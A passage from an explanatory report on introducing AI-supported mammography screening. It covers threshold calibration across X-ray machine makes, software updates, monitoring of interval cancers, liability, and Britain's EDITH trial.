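Suppose two clinics each screen 100,000 women a year and assign a second reader to examinations above this threshold. One clinic uses Siemens machines and the other uses Philips machines. Double reading would find 500 cancers at each clinic.

| | Siemens clinic | Philips clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a second reader | 23,500 | 5,000 |
| Total readings (200,000 with double reading) | 123,500 | 105,000 |
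| Cancers left to one reader | 16 | 182 |
| Of these, missed | 2 | 21 |

The last row assumes that a single reader misses 11.5% of the cancers that two would find. In Norway, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer in 23% of screen-detected cases, so each radiologist missed half of those on average. The true loss could be larger, because cancers with low scores tend to be harder to see. The Philips figures also rest on only 33 cancers. But the example shows why workload is a poor measure of success, since the Philips clinic saves more work but misses about ten times as many cancers.

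Blum and colleagues then chose a separate threshold for each make of machine. Overall, the software flagged 12.7% of examinations instead of 18.6%, and it flagged two more cancers. On Philips machines, it still failed to flag 8 of 33 cancers. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some machines, even though the software's licence covered all three makes in the study.

To set a threshold, a programme can run the software on past local mammograms with known outcomes and choose the cut-off that gives the balance it wants between cancers detected and false positives. This works only if those images resemble the ones the software will read later. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when they differ, using three AI systems and images from three Swedish regions.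 With a threshold set on Philips images, the systems found 13 to 33% fewer cancers on GE images. When the threshold was set on GE images and used on Philips images, detection increased by 11 to 33%, but false positives rose by 63 to 442%. Thresholds set only on images of women aged 40 to 49 more than doubled false positives in the whole population.

In these simulations, the AI decides alone, so they overstate the effect on a programme where radiologists make the recall decisions. But a supplier's default setting can still flag far too many women. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* reports that the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the preset threshold and 13.0% after local calibration, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service.

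### Who may read alone

Radiologists in MASAI needed at least two years' experience to read alone. Most had much more, and the trial did not test whether two years is enough. A programme with many new readers should probably set a higher minimum, since inexperienced radiologists followed wrong AI advice more often in the experiments on automation bias. Some British services use radiographers as screen readers, and MASAI provides no evidence on whether they can safely read alone.

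National rules may determine whether a programme can adopt MASAI's procedure. According to Kelly and colleagues, the NHS requires two human readers for every mammogram, so the national guidelines would have to change before the procedure could become routine in Britain.

Some researchers want to go further and let the AI clear examinations without a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation with tomosynthesis in which triage cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. A reduction that large means some examinations are never read by a radiologist, which MASAI did not test.

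A programme also needs a rule for examinations that the AI cannot score, for example because of breast implants or missing images. In MASAI, two radiologists read these, which is the safest choice. Such examinations made up only 0.6% of the AI group, but the software failed on about 2% of otherwise suitable examinations in the Swiss study, and Kelly and colleagues' workload figures imply that about 7% of British women would still need a second human reader. The programme must plan for days when the system is down. If it has cut its staff to match the lower workload, it will have to delay results or accept single reading without AI.

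### Software updates

A programme that starts now will probably not use Transpara 1.7, the version that MASAI tested, because version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024. In the Norwegian comparison of the two, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Triage like MASAI's would therefore leave 48 of these cancers to one reader instead of 95, and second readings would rise by only about 5%.

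Individual scores changed in both directions, which the average does not show. The new version raised the scores of 58 screen-detected cancers to 10 and lowered the scores of 11 to below 10. Both radiologists had rated 3 of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it, so the share with the top score stayed at about 45%. The new version also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled without finding cancer, up from 25.2%. If radiologists trust the score, this could lead to more false positives.

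Updates to the X-ray machines' own software can matter just as much. In *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, the AI's recall rate roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography equipment, although the AI had not changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the British screening programme, and found many different image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI, but it suggests that a large programme cannot treat its machines as identical.

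A programme can limit the risk by testing each new version of the software on stored local images before switching to it, and by checking the scores again after any change to the X-ray equipment. Its contract should also prohibit the supplier from updating the software without notice.

### What to monitor

Some faults show up within days and others only after years. The table estimates how long a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would need to notice a 20% change in each of four measures, using the rates in MASAI's AI group. Small counts vary by chance, so a 20% change is clear only once the programme would normally have expected about 156 events. A 20% change is then 31 events, or 2.5 times the standard error.

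| Measure | Usual rate | Examinations needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a score of 10 | 7.2% | 2,200 | About a week |
| Recalls | 2.1% | 7,400 | About a month |
| Screen-detected cancers | 6.4 per 1,000 | 24,000 | About three months, plus time for biopsies |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 101,000 | A year of screening, then two years of follow-up |

In practice, all four would take longer. When Kelly and colleagues ran their AI in London clinics, the mix of women varied so much from week to week that gradual changes in performance were hard to detect.

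The early measures can show that a threshold is badly set, but they give little information about missed cancers. Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer, so if an update gave low scores to one type of tumour, the share of high scores would barely change. A fall in screen-detected cancers would be a stronger warning, though detecting more harmless cancers could hide it.

Interval cancers measure the problem directly, but they take time to appear. In the study by Schurz and colleagues, radiologists' measured sensitivity was 93% when the researchers counted only cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, 73% with two years of follow-up and 54% with three. The radiologists' readings were the same each time, but longer follow-up picked up more of the cancers they had not flagged, along with some that had not existed at the time of screening. A programme that checks its results after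 one year will therefore appear to miss very few cancers.

If late diagnoses take another six months to reach the cancer registry, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would need three and a half years to confirm a 20% rise in interval cancers. By then it would have screened about 350,000 women. An average Swedish region screens fewer than 40,000 a year and would need longer, so regions have good reason to pool their data.

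Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, say that monitoring is mandatory after AI is introduced. They recommend tracking recalls, biopsies and detected cancers, but none of these measures missed cancers directly. A programme should therefore also track interval cancers. It should record the AI score, software version and machine for each examination so that it can trace the cause of a problem years later.

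### Who is responsible for a missed cancer

Under the MASAI procedure, a radiologist makes every decision to clear or recall a woman, so responsibility should normally stay with the radiologist and the healthcare provider. In Sweden, the Patient Injury Act lets a patient claim compensation from the provider's insurance for an avoidable diagnostic error without proving negligence, whether or not the provider used AI.

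The manufacturer's responsibility is less clear. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects in software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But a low score for a woman who is later found to have cancer does not prove a defect, since every screening method misses some cancers. *Bridging Pixels and Practice*, a review of AI in mammography, treats legal responsibility for harm from AI as an open question. It reports that some women thought both software developers and radiologists should answer for AI errors.

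Records of the scores could also affect disputes. In MASAI, radiologists cleared about 60% of the women whom the software flagged as extra high risk, and most of those decisions were probably correct. But if one of these women later has an interval cancer, the record will show that the software had flagged her. Schiaffino and colleagues say radiologists need not explain in their report why they overruled the AI. A short note of the reason would still help the clinic review the case. Without one, radiologists who fear blame could recall too many women.

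### What health authorities have decided

Sweden's regions run their own screening, and not all waited for the trial. The hospital in Linköping had already introduced the software in 2021. To help with choosing software, Swedish researchers, hospitals and regional cancer centres have built VAI-B, a platform that tests commercial AI systems on stored Swedish mammograms. Schurz and colleagues used VAI-B for their study.

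At the European level, Schiaffino and colleagues wrote in August 2025, before MASAI had reported interval cancers, that AI in mammography screening is "likely beneficial and could be carefully recommended". They thought it could at least partly replace one of the two readers, but did not know the best way to introduce it. They advised that AI remain an optional aid, because no study had shown better long-term outcomes.

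Britain is running its own trial first. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, about a year and a half after the original start date reported in the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. It will include nearly 700,000 women at about 30 sites. According to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), the NHS will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as current practice.

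The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups of equal size:

- In the control group, two human readers assess each mammogram.
- In one AI group, the software replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first reader may have missed.
- In the other AI group, the software scores the images first. One person reads those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and images with very high scores always go to arbitration. This is the closest to MASAI.

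EDITH randomly assigns whole clinic days to a group, so all women screened at a site on the same day get the same type of reading. Each site uses one AI program, also chosen at random. Women take part unless they opt out, and those whose images the AI cannot read get two human readers. The design addresses several of MASAI's limitations by including many centres, several AI programs and different makes of machine, and the researchers will compare results by ethnicity.

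The primary outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers consider one additional cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI's early results. They will accept at most 2 more recalls per 1,000. A rise in detection alone would leave the same doubt about overdiagnosis that MASAI left. Interval cancers are a secondary outcome. The last women are due to join in November 2028, so three years of follow-up will not be complete before late 2031.

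Waiting for EDITH should give a much more precise answer. With about 220,000 women per group and Britain's rate of 2.9 per 1,000, each group would have around 640 interval cancers. By a rough calculation that ignores the grouping by clinic day, EDITH would have about a 60% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, compared with a 13% chance for MASAI. If the methods were equally good, EDITH could typically rule out an increase of more than about 12%.

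The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned in its statement, *Real potential but not a quick fix*, that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. MASAI's figures support that caution, because the 44% reduction applies only to reading screening mammograms, and radiologists still have to examine the women they recall.

### Adopting now or waiting

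The MASAI researchers think their results could justify introducing AI, particularly where staff are short, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The argument is strongest for programmes that struggle to provide double reading at all. If a shortage of radiologists delays results or lengthens the time between screenings, women are already worse off, and waiting until the 2030s for EDITH would prolong this. The evidence for double reading also has weaknesses, since it comes largely from older observational studies, whereas MASAI was randomised.

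The main reason to wait is that a programme could not easily undo some effects of using AI. Once it has fewer trained readers, it cannot quickly return to double reading, and a rise in interval cancers might take more than three years to confirm. Some of the additional cancers found with AI may be overdiagnosed, and the next screening round should help to clarify how many. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists a randomised trial in a second health system as a priority because only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI program, has shown that AI increases detection. A programme with enough radiologists, three-year intervals or machines on which the AI is untested loses little by waiting.

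Programmes can also introduce the AI in steps. They can first run it in the background to check the scores on their own images, then use triage with two readers for scores of 8 to 10, and reduce double reading further only if the results remain good. If they introduce it on randomly chosen clinic days, as EDITH does, they can use the remaining days as a control group. This would make it much easier to tell whether the AI caused a later rise or fall in interval cancers.
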